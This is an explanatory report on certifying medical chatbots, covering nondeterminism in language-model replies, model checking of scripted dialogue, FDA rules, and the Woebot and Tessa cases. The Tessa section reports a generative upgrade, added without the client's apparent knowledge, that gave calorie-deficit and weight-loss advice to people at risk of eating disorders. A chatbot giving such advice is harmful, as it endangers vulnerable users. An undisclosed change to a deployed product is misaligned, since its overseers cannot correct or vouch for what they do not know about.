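# Certifying generative and agentic medical chatbots in place of scripted ones

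## Scripted dialogue, generative agents and what certification asks

A medical chatbot is a program that converses with patients or clinicians about symptoms, treatment or mental health. For a long time, most were scripted. People wrote every reply in advance, and fixed rules determined which one appeared. Newer chatbots are generative. A language model composes each reply during the conversation, so nobody reads it before the patient does. Some are also agentic, meaning that they plan steps, use other software or act outside the conversation, for example by looking up a medical record or booking an appointment.

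Regulators in the United States and Europe treat many medical chatbots as medical devices. They expect evidence that a device is safe before it goes on sale and control over changes to it afterwards. They designed both requirements largely for software that does the same thing each time it runs.

### A script as states and transitions

The simplest scripted dialogue system consists of states and transitions. In each state the program shows one fixed text, and the user's answer determines which state comes next. A small symptom check needs only four states:

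| State | Text on the screen | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do you have chest pain now? | State 3 | State 2 |
| 2 | Are you short of breath while resting? | State 3 | State 4 |
| 3 | Call an ambulance now. | End | End |
| 4 | Rest, and see a doctor if you feel worse. | End | End |

If the user types anything else, the program repeats its question. That makes six transitions to test (yes, no and anything else, from each of two questions), and a tester can try them all in a few minutes. A doctor can read the four texts even faster. Commercial scripts are far larger, but the same method works for them, and the same inputs will produce the same replies on every run.

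Scripted dialogue is rigid, so a person who types "it's more of a tightness" gets the same question again. *An intention-oriented multi-agent dialogue system for patient-centered decision-making* notes that systems of this type have a low error rate but cannot handle input outside their predefined range.

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a looser design built on a frame, which is a set of slots for the program to fill. A medical frame might have slots for a symptom, its duration and its severity. In simple versions, the program asks prewritten questions until every slot has a value, then queries a database and reports the result through a template. Most such systems use machine learning to extract the values from the user's sentences, and this step can make mistakes, such as reading "two weeks" as "two days". A mistake can bring up the wrong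 text or put the wrong value in a slot, but the program can still only use sentences that people wrote in advance.

### How a language model produces a reply

A language model generates each reply one token at a time instead of choosing from stored replies. A token is a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Jurafsky and Martin describe how a chatbot uses these probabilities to produce an answer. The software joins the maker's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's message into a single text, splits the text into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers. A neural network then computes the probabilities for the next token. The software selects a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until it selects a special token that marks the end of the reply.

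In the textbook's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the candidates for the next word are "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) and "that" (0.08). Usually the software draws at random in proportion to these probabilities, which engineers call sampling. Two runs would agree on this word about a third of the time, since 0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.33. Each selected word becomes part of the input for the next, so an early difference affects the rest of the reply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, told its advisers in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that a maker may intend a product to give varying outputs for the same input.

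A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature T, the software replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results so they add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, "all" rises from 44 to 58 percent and "that" falls from 8 to 2 percent. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100 percent, and the choice is no longer random.

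A model set to temperature zero often gives different replies to the same input, although in theory it should give only one. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines sent a large open model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

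Replies can vary because computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so a patient's reply can depend on how many other people are online. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process a batch of requests in a separate test on a smaller model.

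The Feynman replies diverged over a harmless detail, and the count of 80 doesn't measure how often such a difference would matter to a patient. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size, the number of chips and the chip version can all alter replies. In models that write out their reasoning first, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow until they affect the answer's accuracy as well as its wording.

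Even perfect repeatability would guarantee the same reply only for identical input. "My chest feels tight" and "I have a tight feeling in my chest" are different sequences of tokens, so the network computes different probabilities for each. When two candidate words are almost equally probable, a change of wording can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply depends on that word. Testers cannot try every wording. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token messages, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

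The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) suggests some possible tests for this problem but sets no policy. The tests include paraphrases and repeated runs, according to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

### Deterministic, locked, adaptive, agentic

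These four words describe different properties, and a product can have several of them at once. They don't form a single scale from safe to risky, though people often use them that way.

A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. A model is locked if its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, do not change in use. It is adaptive if it changes after release, through retraining or learning in use. A system is agentic if it plans steps, uses tools or takes actions outside the conversation.

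The symptom check above is deterministic and locked, meaning that it stays as its makers left it. A language model with frozen parameters and random sampling is locked but not deterministic. The same model run at temperature zero with the Thinking Machines fix is both, but nobody can say how it will reply to a sentence that nobody has tried. An adaptive model can be quite predictable between updates. For example, a risk score that its maker retrains every three months gives the same patient the same score until the next retraining.

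In its 2024 glossary, the FDA defined a locked model as one that gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. A language model that has fixed parameters but samples its output meets only the second condition. The distinction matters because, as of November 2024, the FDA had not authorized any AI device with an unlocked model. A maker of a generative chatbot can truthfully say that its model's parameters are fixed, but a reader who has the FDA's definition in mind may wrongly conclude that the same input will always give the same output.

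A chatbot's behavior can change even when its model's parameters are fixed. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt can make a model perform a new task without altering any parameter, and that whatever the model picked up this way is lost when the conversation ends. A product can preserve some of it by saving notes and feeding them into the next conversation. Agents add another source of variation. Their textbook describes an agent as a token predictor that can also generate commands to other programs, such as a search engine, a calendar or a database. In one common design, called ReAct, the agent loops through reasoning, action and observation, and the result of every action is added to the text from which the model generates its next step. The agent's behavior therefore depends on what the search engine or database returned that day.

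Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the August discussion paper, lists six places where a generative device can change: the underlying model, prompts, retrieval, guardrails, orchestration logic and the user interface. Memory and tools can change too. The examples here are invented, but each is an ordinary event in running such a product.

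| Part of the product | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Foundation model (the general-purpose model underneath, often another company's) | The supplier puts a new version behind the same connection |
| Prompt | The maker adds a line asking for shorter replies, and a warning drops off the end |
| Retrieved documents | A hospital swaps an old treatment guideline for a new one |
| Memory | Notes from a patient's earlier chats enter the next one |
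| Tools | The owner of a drug database changes how it reports doses |
| Guardrails (filters on input and output) | The maker loosens a filter that blocked too many harmless questions |
| Orchestration (the code that orders the steps) | A second model now checks drafts before they go out |
| Interface | A free-text box replaces a set of buttons |

Only the change in the first row alters the foundation model's parameters. In several rows, the person who makes the change does not work for the device's maker and may not know the device exists.

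### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means checking that software meets its written specification. For the symptom check, the specification is the table of states, and a tester verifies the program by trying all six transitions. Validation means checking that the finished product meets its users' needs and its intended use. A program can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, some people having a heart attack feel pain in the jaw or arm and none in the chest. Such a person may answer "no" twice, and the program will correctly follow its script and tell them to rest.

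Verifying a generative chatbot is a statistical problem. Suppose the specification requires the chatbot to advise anyone who reports chest pain to call an ambulance, and it complies in all 1,000 independent test conversations. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 0.3 percent. The test therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, failure rates above roughly 3 in 1,000, but not lower ones. This bound applies only to patients who write like those in the test conversations.

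In certification, an outside body reviews the evidence and states in writing that a product or its maker meets set requirements. People also use the word loosely for any official permission to sell a product. Three kinds of organization take part in certification.

A regulator is a public authority with legal power over the market. The FDA sorts devices into Class I, II or III by risk and reviews most of the riskier ones itself before sale. Strictly speaking, it clears, grants or approves devices, depending on the route, rather than certifying them. In the European Union, notified bodies do much of the review before sale. These are organizations, many of them private companies, that national authorities designate for the job. A notified body audits the maker's quality system, examines the technical file and issues a certificate, after which the maker may put the CE mark on the product. Makers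 of most of the lowest-risk devices declare conformity on their own.

A standards committee brings together experts from industry, medicine, government and testing laboratories, who agree on how to do a piece of work properly and publish the result. IEC 62304, the international standard for the lifecycle of medical device software, was developed this way. The committee does not approve products, but regulators and notified bodies accept conformity with a standard as part of a maker's evidence.

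### Intended use

Certification requirements apply to a chatbot only if it counts as a medical device, which depends mainly on its intended use. Under US law, devices include products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Officials infer intent from the maker's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. The same foundation model can power an office assistant and a chatbot that diagnoses rashes, but only the chatbot is a device.

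In 2024, the FDA described how its oversight varies with what the software does. Software for hospital administration is likely not a device. A tool that generates health reminders for people with chronic diseases may be one, but the agency may choose not to enforce the rules against it. Software that gives a particular patient a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation is subject to the agency's full oversight.

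Generative output can blur these lines. The FDA's example is an app that tells users whether the literature reports interactions between a given herb and a given drug. The agency generally leaves such apps alone because it considers them low-risk. But if the app used a poorly controlled language model, it might also suggest a different herb or drug, which amounts to directing treatment, whatever the maker intended. Uncertainty about what the model will generate therefore creates uncertainty about which rules apply. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from another law firm, notes that the 2026 discussion paper leaves open which generative functions are devices.

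The FDA has been clearer about responsibility. Its older guidance on off-the-shelf software states that a device maker who builds on someone else's program gives up control of that program's lifecycle but "still bears the responsibility" for the device's safety and performance. Covington finds the same position in the 2026 paper, under which the device maker must evaluate the finished device, not just the foundation model.

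The maker of a generative chatbot must therefore work out what it can show before release, when nobody can read the replies in advance, and what must happen when the product changes. Makers of fixed software usually handle changes through change control. They assess, test, approve and record each proposed change, and in the United States they can sometimes get a list of future changes authorized ahead of time. But change control starts with someone proposing a change, and if a supplier updates the foundation model without notice, the chatbot's maker may learn of it only from the replies.

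## Woebot: what can be checked in a scripted chatbot

Woebot was a mental health chatbot that led people through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a treatment in which patients learn to notice and question the thoughts that lower their mood. The psychologist Alison Darcy founded its maker, Woebot Health, in 2017. The Digital Medicine Society's case study *Making behavioral health radically accessible* reports 1.5 million users. People wrote every sentence Woebot could display, so the company could check far more before release than the maker of a generative chatbot can.

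### Prewritten lines and five classifiers

Woebot Health's writers composed the lines, and its clinicians reviewed them. For programs meant for clinical use, the company also rated treatment fidelity, meaning how closely whole conversations followed established therapy. The lines were arranged in a large decision tree, where each answer determined the next line, as in the four-state symptom check.

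Users could pick a suggested reply or type their own. To handle typed replies, Woebot used classifiers, machine learning models that sort text into a fixed list of categories. Woebot Health (2024) described five uses for them. Three were to classify the user's problem (such as sleep, money worries or relationships), mood and current activity. The other two were meant to detect when someone had stopped following the prompts or had used language that suggested danger.

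In the company's example, a user types that they are worried their coworkers don't like them. The classifier picks two categories, one for stress or anxiety and one for relationship problems, and Woebot asks whether that sounds right. If Woebot detected worrying language, it offered a list of emergency numbers and crisis lines. The company stressed that Woebot was not a crisis service and that no staff read such messages as they came in.

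### The 2017 trial

Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile published the first randomized trial of Woebot, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, in 2017, the year the company began. They recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through social media at a US university, all of whom said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. They used a computer to randomly assign 34 to use Woebot for two weeks and directed the other 36 to a government ebook about depression in college students.

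The main measure of depression was the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on which a higher score means worse symptoms. At the end, the average score was 11.1 in the Woebot group and 13.7 in the ebook group. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to moderate, and both averages were in the questionnaire's "moderate" range. Anxiety did not differ between the groups. Woebot's users checked in 12 times on average. They rated their overall satisfaction 4.3 out of 5, while the ebook group rated theirs 3.4.

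The trial was small and short, and had no follow-up. Participants knew which treatment they were getting, and Darcy, the company's founder, was one of the three authors. In the ebook group 31 percent dropped out, compared with 9 percent in the Woebot group, so the researchers had to estimate many of the missing scores. The ebook taught no CBT, so the trial cannot show whether the conversation helped or only the exercises. Later evidence is somewhat stronger. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, describes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot reduced depression about as well as clinician-led group CBT.

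Throughout the 2017 trial, Woebot's decision tree stayed the same for every participant, and its parameters did not adjust to what people typed. All 34 users therefore tried the same product, and the result is evidence about a single version, which the company could store, compare with later versions and release unchanged.

### From 59,049 conversations to 30 transitions

Testers can verify a script much more thoroughly than a trial can. Suppose a script far simpler than Woebot's has ten turns, with three buttons at each turn, and every button leads to the next turn. There are then 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible conversations. A tester who spent one minute on each would need about 25 working weeks.

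Testing every possible conversation would mostly repeat the same checks. If the program stores only the number of the current turn, its behavior at turn 7 cannot depend on which buttons the user pressed at turns 1 to 6. Each turn is then a single state with three transitions, one for each button, and the ten-turn script has 30 transitions. A tester can try them all in three conversations by always pressing the first button in one, the second in another and the third in the last.

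This shortcut works only if the state includes everything the program stores. Woebot stored more than its place in the tree. For example, it chose content to suit the user's mood and later asked about goals the user had set. If the invented script stores the first answer and uses it in later turns, turns 2 to 10 need three versions each, which makes 28 states and 84 transitions. If it stores every answer, there are 29,524 states and 88,572 transitions, which are too many to test by hand but very few for a computer.

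A maker who wants a fully checkable script has to limit the chatbot's memory as well as its sentences. Forty remembered yes-or-no facts allow about a trillion combinations (2⁴⁰), and each could in principle lead to different behavior.

### Proving that the crisis message is always within reach

Suppose the third button at every turn of the invented script reads "I need help now". Pressing it should bring up a crisis message with emergency numbers before the conversation continues. One sensible requirement is that the user can reach this message from every turn.

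A computer can check that the crisis message is reachable from every turn by working backwards from that message. It first marks every turn with a button leading straight to the crisis message. Then it marks every turn with a button leading to a marked turn, and repeats this step until it finds no more turns to mark. Any turn still unmarked breaks the requirement.

Suppose the writers forgot to attach the message to the button at turn 7. The script still passes, because the user can continue to turn 8 and press the button there. If they had forgotten it at turn 10, the script would fail, because the user would have no later chance to get the message. A person in danger should not have to ask twice, so a better requirement is that pressing the button at any turn immediately brings up the message. The script with the fault at turn 7 fails this requirement.

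Programs called model checkers automate such searches. The user describes the states and transitions and writes a requirement in formal notation. The model checker then explores every state the system can reach. If the requirement fails, the model checker can usually produce a sequence of steps that leads to the failure, so the writers know where to look.

Computation tree logic (CTL) is a common notation. In CTL, AG means "at every point in every possible conversation", EF means "some way of continuing leads to", EX means "at least one next step leads to" and AX means "every next step leads to". The symbols ∨, → and ¬ stand for "or", "if … then" and "not".

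| Requirement | In CTL | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| There are no dead ends before the conversation is over | AG (end ∨ EX true) | The user goes round in a loop |
| The crisis message is always within reach | AG EF crisis | The first press of the help button does nothing |
| The help button works at once | AG (help → AX crisis) | The user types a message instead of pressing the button |
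| A banned sentence never appears | AG ¬banned | The script contains a harmful sentence that nobody thought to ban |

Four of Woebot's users in the 2017 trial complained of conversations that looped. Checking the requirement AG EF end, which means that the user can always reach the end of the conversation, would catch a loop with no exit but not one whose exit is merely hard to find.

Banned sentences are the easiest item to check because all of the text is in a searchable file. Checking whether a sentence fits its context takes more work. Fitzpatrick and colleagues quote one of Woebot's cheerful lines, "Yay, always good to hear that!", which would be cruel in reply to an account of abuse. So reviewers need to read each reply together with the answer that triggers it. The invented script has 30 such pairs, which would take a careful clinician an hour to review.

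Researchers have used model checking on chatbots outside such toy examples. *An ontology-based chatbot for crises management* (2020) describes a chatbot that answers questions about the coronavirus. Its developers modelled the conversation engine as a state machine and checked it with the model checker UPPAAL. *A Modeling Strategy for the Verification of Context-Oriented Chatbot Conversational Flows* (Silva, Rodrigues and Canedo, 2023) sets out a method for checking whole conversation flows in this way, so that developers could find faults during design and avoid having to rebuild the flow from scratch.

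These proofs apply to a model of the chatbot, which may differ from the program patients use. *RV4Chatbot* (2024) instead uses a monitor to compare real conversations with a formal specification as they take place. The monitor checks the actual program's behavior, but it can detect a fault only after the fault occurs in a conversation.

Ordinary testing tools often cover less than either method. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2026) finds that existing tools mostly test one request and one response at a time and cannot explore multi-step conversations. Parts of a script may therefore go untested even when the whole script could be checked.

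This kind of checking can also work on a chatbot that isn't deterministic. *Emora STDM* (2020), a framework for building dialogue systems, chooses at random among the replies its developers allow in a given state, so two users who give the same answers may see different conversations. A model checker can still follow each allowed reply because the list is finite, whereas a language model that composes its own sentences has no such list.

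When there is no list of replies to check, one alternative is to estimate probabilities. Dettori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Understand How I Feel?*, built a model of therapy sessions from annotated transcripts. The model moves between phases of the conversation with probabilities taken from the data, and it tracks the patient's mood. They then used statistical model checking, which runs many random simulations, to estimate how often a session would end with the patient in a sufficiently positive mood. The estimate was 20 to 29 percent if the therapist always made the move that improved mood most, and 17 to 26 percent if the therapist chose moves at random.

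Dettori and colleagues conclude that the mood-improving strategy did better on all three of their requirements, but its ranges overlap with those of random choice on each requirement, so the advantage is uncertain. The estimates also concern types of move, such as asking a question or showing sympathy. A language model could make the recommended move and still phrase it badly.

### What happens when the user types

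Buttons limit the user to three inputs per turn. If the user can instead type 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000²⁰ possible messages, or about 10⁹⁴, which is too many to test, as it is with a generative chatbot.

A classifier reduces all these messages to a short list again. It assigns each message one or more known categories, and the writers can prepare a branch for each category. They can add a catch-all for messages that fit no category. In Emora STDM this is called an "error transition", and the framework logs the messages that trigger it so that developers can improve the script. If every state has a catch-all, none of the 10⁹⁴ messages leads to a dead end.

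The proofs about the decision tree therefore still hold when users type free text, but they apply only after a message has been classified. They can show that everyone whose message is labeled "in danger" will see the crisis message, but not that everyone who is in danger will get that label.

The maker needs statistics to check the labels. Woebot Health monitored its classifiers for accuracy, precision and recall, and the differences between these measures matter a great deal for rare events. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 test messages disclose abuse, and the classifier flags 25 messages, 16 of them correctly. Recall, the share of disclosures it catches, is 16/20, or 80 percent. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 16/25, or 64 percent. Accuracy, the share of all messages it labels correctly, is 98.7 percent.

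A classifier that never flagged anything would score 98 percent on that last measure, so a high score is weak evidence that the classifier works. Recall is more useful here because it reflects the four people who disclosed abuse and got a reply meant for something else.

Woebot's classifiers made many mistakes with less urgent messages. When the company tested a partly generative version of the chatbot, a language model was about twice as accurate as the usual classifier at identifying the user's problem, Darcy wrote in a post for Woebot Health. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so the usual classifier was right at most about half the time on that measure.

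This was tolerable partly because Woebot asked users to confirm its interpretation. If it mistook a sleep problem for a money worry, the user could answer "no". Darcy also saw the question as a form of empathy and a way to leave the user in charge. But the question is a weak safeguard when Woebot misses a disclosure, because rejecting the wrong category does not by itself bring up the crisis message, and a frightened child may not try again.

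In 2018 the BBC tested how Woebot and Wysa, another chatbot that then used prewritten replies, responded to children in trouble. The apps failed to respond properly to disclosures of sexual abuse, eating disorders and drug use. According to Mental Health Today's *Are chatbots really the answer for young people's mental health*, neither told an apparent victim to seek emergency help. BBC Science Focus' *Rise of the therapy chatbots* says that Woebot inadvertently endorsed child sexual exploitation and that the problem has since been addressed.

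Woebot could only display stored text, so someone must have written the offending line for a different situation. Either the software failed to recognize the disclosure or the tree had no branch for it. A check for dead ends or banned sentences would probably have missed the problem, because the line was harmless in its intended context and inappropriate only as a reply to a message its writers had not foreseen.

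### Correct scripts, wrong advice

A scripted chatbot can also give bad advice when its classifier and tree both meet their specifications. CBT often asks people to test a negative thought against the evidence. For example, a user might type that her partner will be furious if she comes home late. The classifier correctly labels this as anxiety and a relationship problem, and the tree selects the matching exercise, which asks her to consider whether she is exaggerating. If her partner is violent, this advice is dangerous.

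A model checker can find this fault only if someone has written a requirement against it. A clinician might notice it while reading the script, and a trial might reveal it if enough people in that situation took part. The 2017 trial, with 34 users over two weeks, was unlikely to reveal it. A script has the advantage that the clinician can read all of it, and once she corrects the exercise, the old wording will not come back.

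A scripted chatbot can also fail because it is rigid. The most common complaint in the 2017 trial, from ten users, was that Woebot could not understand some responses or got confused by unexpected answers. A reporter for Scientific American found her chats with Woebot and Wysa "prescriptive and flat", although she noted that prewritten replies kept the bots from going badly wrong. Most participants still used Woebot nearly every day during the trial, but two weeks is too short to tell whether they would have continued.

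Wysa has since moved from pure scripting to a combination of generative AI and fixed rules, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for families, recently rated Wysa an unacceptable risk for teenagers after it celebrated purging and rapid weight loss in tests. Those results are not evidence about chatbots whose every line is prewritten.

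### The FDA and the closure of the app

Woebot never obtained the FDA's authorization as a medical device, despite how much its maker could check. According to the Digital Medicine Society's case study, the agency had not evaluated, cleared or approved the company's versions for adults, adolescents and mothers. The company had a certificate under ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at medical device makers. Such a certificate covers how a company works, including how it documents and reviews its software, but does not establish that a particular chatbot is safe or helps patients.

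The company did seek permission for a separate prescription product, WB001, an eight-week program for postpartum depression that used the Woebot chatbot under a clinician's supervision. In May 2021 the FDA designated it a breakthrough device, a status for promising products that address serious conditions. Woebot Health said at the time that the designation gave it more contact with the agency during review and priority once it applied. The designation did not allow the company to sell WB001, for which it still needed clinical evidence.

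The company never produced that evidence. In February 2023, *Woebot happy to enroll first patient in postpartum depression trial* (Boyle, 2023) reported that the pivotal trial, the main study meant to support an application, had its first participant. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, *Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic*, lists the trial as terminated with seven patients. The company also withdrew a planned follow-up study before anyone had joined. The record for *A Six-Month Prospective Follow-Up Study of WB001* gives the reason only as an "internal company decision".

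WB001 did not get FDA clearance, but MamaLift Plus, a rival eight-week program for postpartum depression, did (MGH Center for Women's Mental Health, *FDA Clears Digital Therapeutic for the Treatment of Postpartum Depression*). In the MamaLift Plus trial, 82 of 95 users improved by a clinically meaningful amount, compared with 11 of 46 people in the control group. So the FDA's requirements were demanding, but another company could meet them for the same condition.

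In April 2025 Woebot Health emailed its users that the nonprescription app would close on June 30, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Darcy told Mario Aguilar, a reporter at the health news outlet STAT, that she blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). These were a problem even before the company began working out how to add generative AI. Then it also lacked FDA guidance on how developers should test products based on language models. Darcy believes AI is moving faster than the agency can regulate it, according to the summary of STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025).

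The lack of guidance cannot explain why the scripted product stalled, since its replies contained no generated text. Its maker could read and test every line, but the FDA also wanted evidence that patients got better, which only an expensive trial could provide. Darcy is also a founder explaining her own company's decision. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework* also points to a commercial reason, a growing preference for generative chatbots over scripted ones.

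Woebot's commercial app used prewritten lines and had been tested in randomized trials, and the company had publicly called for regulation of mental health products. Woebot is therefore not a good example of AI therapy that moves ahead of its evidence and its regulators, although *Features and functionality of the Iterapi platform for internet-based psychological treatments* treats the app's closure as a warning about that. After closing the app, Darcy kept a team of nine to develop something new, and this time they planned to avoid the FDA.

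## Tessa: a tested script changed after release

Tessa was a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders. Like Woebot, it displayed prewritten replies, and researchers tested it in a randomized trial before its public release. The company that ran it later added a feature that could generate new answers. In May 2023, visitors to the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, reported that Tessa's replies included weight-loss advice.

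### A scripted program and its trial

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and other universities wrote Tessa's program, Body Positive, with funding from NEDA. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University, helped lead the team. The program ran on a platform owned by X2AI, which later changed its name to Cass.

The team adapted an older online course that worked better when a human moderator guided people through it. Because moderators cost money, the team hoped a chatbot could provide some of the same encouragement. Body Positive had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as the thin ideal, exercise and binge eating.

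Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe correcting Tessa's script in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. Over six months, they reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, along with Tessa's replies. In one exchange, Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, the user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa replied with praise. The team replaced the praise with a neutral thank-you, but the new reply still did not address the fasting.

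Tessa usually failed because users typed things its writers had not foreseen. If someone asked a question outside the script, Tessa replied that it had no good answer yet and returned the user to the current topic.

Tessa did contain some AI, an algorithm that judged whether a comment was positive or negative, and Chan and colleagues called the result a "hybrid model". Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, go further and argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based. They cite an exchange in which a user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and Tessa told her to keep recognizing her great qualities. But that reply was a fixed line, and the team used the algorithm partly to prevent such mismatches. The tested version could not compose its own replies, though like Woebot it could pick the wrong scripted one.

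Fitzsimmons-Craft and her colleagues reported their trial in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). They recruited 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder and followed them for six months. According to the medical news site MDedge, they randomly assigned 352 to Tessa and 348 to a waiting list, and the women's average age was 21.

At six months, concern about weight and shape had fallen 0.19 standard deviations more in the Tessa group, a small difference. Overall eating disorder symptoms had also fallen more in the Tessa group at three months, but not at six. The researchers found no difference between the groups in depression, anxiety or how much the women had adopted thinness as an ideal.

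The trial also suggested that Tessa might prevent new cases. At six months, the odds of still having no clinical eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the Tessa group as in the waiting-list group (95 percent confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). An odds ratio can make a difference seem larger than it is. If, for example, 90 percent of the waiting-list group had stayed free of a disorder (odds of 9 to 1), the figure for the Tessa group would be about 95 percent.

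Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist who sat on NEDA's research council, called the design "very preliminary". She told MDedge that testing Tessa against a waiting list shows whether it is better than nothing, but not how it compares with other help.

### Release, upgrade and withdrawal

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) says NEDA offered it to visitors at risk of an eating disorder but not to those who seemed to have one. Before the launch, however, Fitzsimmons-Craft had told MDedge Tessa would be for both groups. During development, the team had referred anyone who screened positive for a disorder to other help.

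Later in 2022, Cass added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa. The company's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called this an "enhanced question and answer feature" and part of a systems upgrade, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

The first known complaint came in October 2022. Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder organization, had screenshots of Tessa urging her to eat fruit or another "healthy" snack instead of a bag of chips. NEDA passed them on, and the passage soon disappeared. Rauws says that in early 2023 NEDA reported another answer that broke its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it right away.

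On May 24, 2023, NPR reported that NEDA was closing its helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before. NEDA had told volunteers that it would "pivot" to Tessa, although its chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said the two decisions were separate. The news led many people to try the chatbot over the Memorial Day weekend.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa after hearing the news. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it was soon advising her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. According to Maxwell, NEDA at first posted that her account was a lie, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). The psychologist Alexis Conason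 then got similar advice. NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30.

At first nobody outside Cass seemed to know what had happened. WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) described Tessa as a chatbot without generative AI, and Fitzsimmons-Craft said she did not know how the advice had got in. Thompson mentioned "bad actors trying to trick Tessa" in an email quoted in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023). Rauws would not tell a reporter for The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) whether Tessa had generative features, but he confirmed to the newspaper the following week that it did.

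The parties still disagree about where the harmful text came from:

| Incident | Cass | The designers | NEDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: advice about "healthy" snacks | Prewritten text, unrelated to generative AI | Not in the program they designed | Passed on the complaint |
| Early 2023: an answer outside NEDA's guidelines, details unpublished | Came from the generative feature | No comment reported | Thompson does not know which incident Rauws means |
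| May 2023: calorie limits and weight-loss targets | Says the generative feature occasionally broke its guidelines | Not in their program, and apparently AI-generated | Did not know about the feature or approve it |

Cass and the designers could both be right about the snacks if someone added a prewritten line after the designers finished their work. Body Positive included a conversation on healthy eating, so the line would have suited the subject. That doesn't show who wrote it, but a dated copy of the script would.

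Rauws and Thompson also disagree about whether NEDA permitted the upgrade. Rauws says NEDA's contract covered it, while Thompson says that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused. Both accounts could be true, because a contract can permit upgrades in general without anyone mentioning a particular one.

### What 25 messages in 25,000 means

NEDA said Tessa went "off messaging" in 0.1 percent of more than 25,000 messages that weekend. That is about 25 messages, the number Thompson said Cass had found. The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss* (2023) gives the total as 28,000, which would make it about 28.

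The choice of denominator makes a bigger difference. If the 25,000 messages include those that users typed, the failure rate among Tessa's own messages was higher. During development, Tessa sent about two of every three messages. At that ratio, it sent about 16,700 over the weekend, and the 25 harmful ones were 0.15 percent of them. Many of the 16,700 presumably came from the script. If, hypothetically, the generative feature wrote one in ten, including all 25 harmful ones, then 1.5 percent of its messages were harmful.

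A user who receives 100 messages, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of being harmful, has a 9.5 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful message (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

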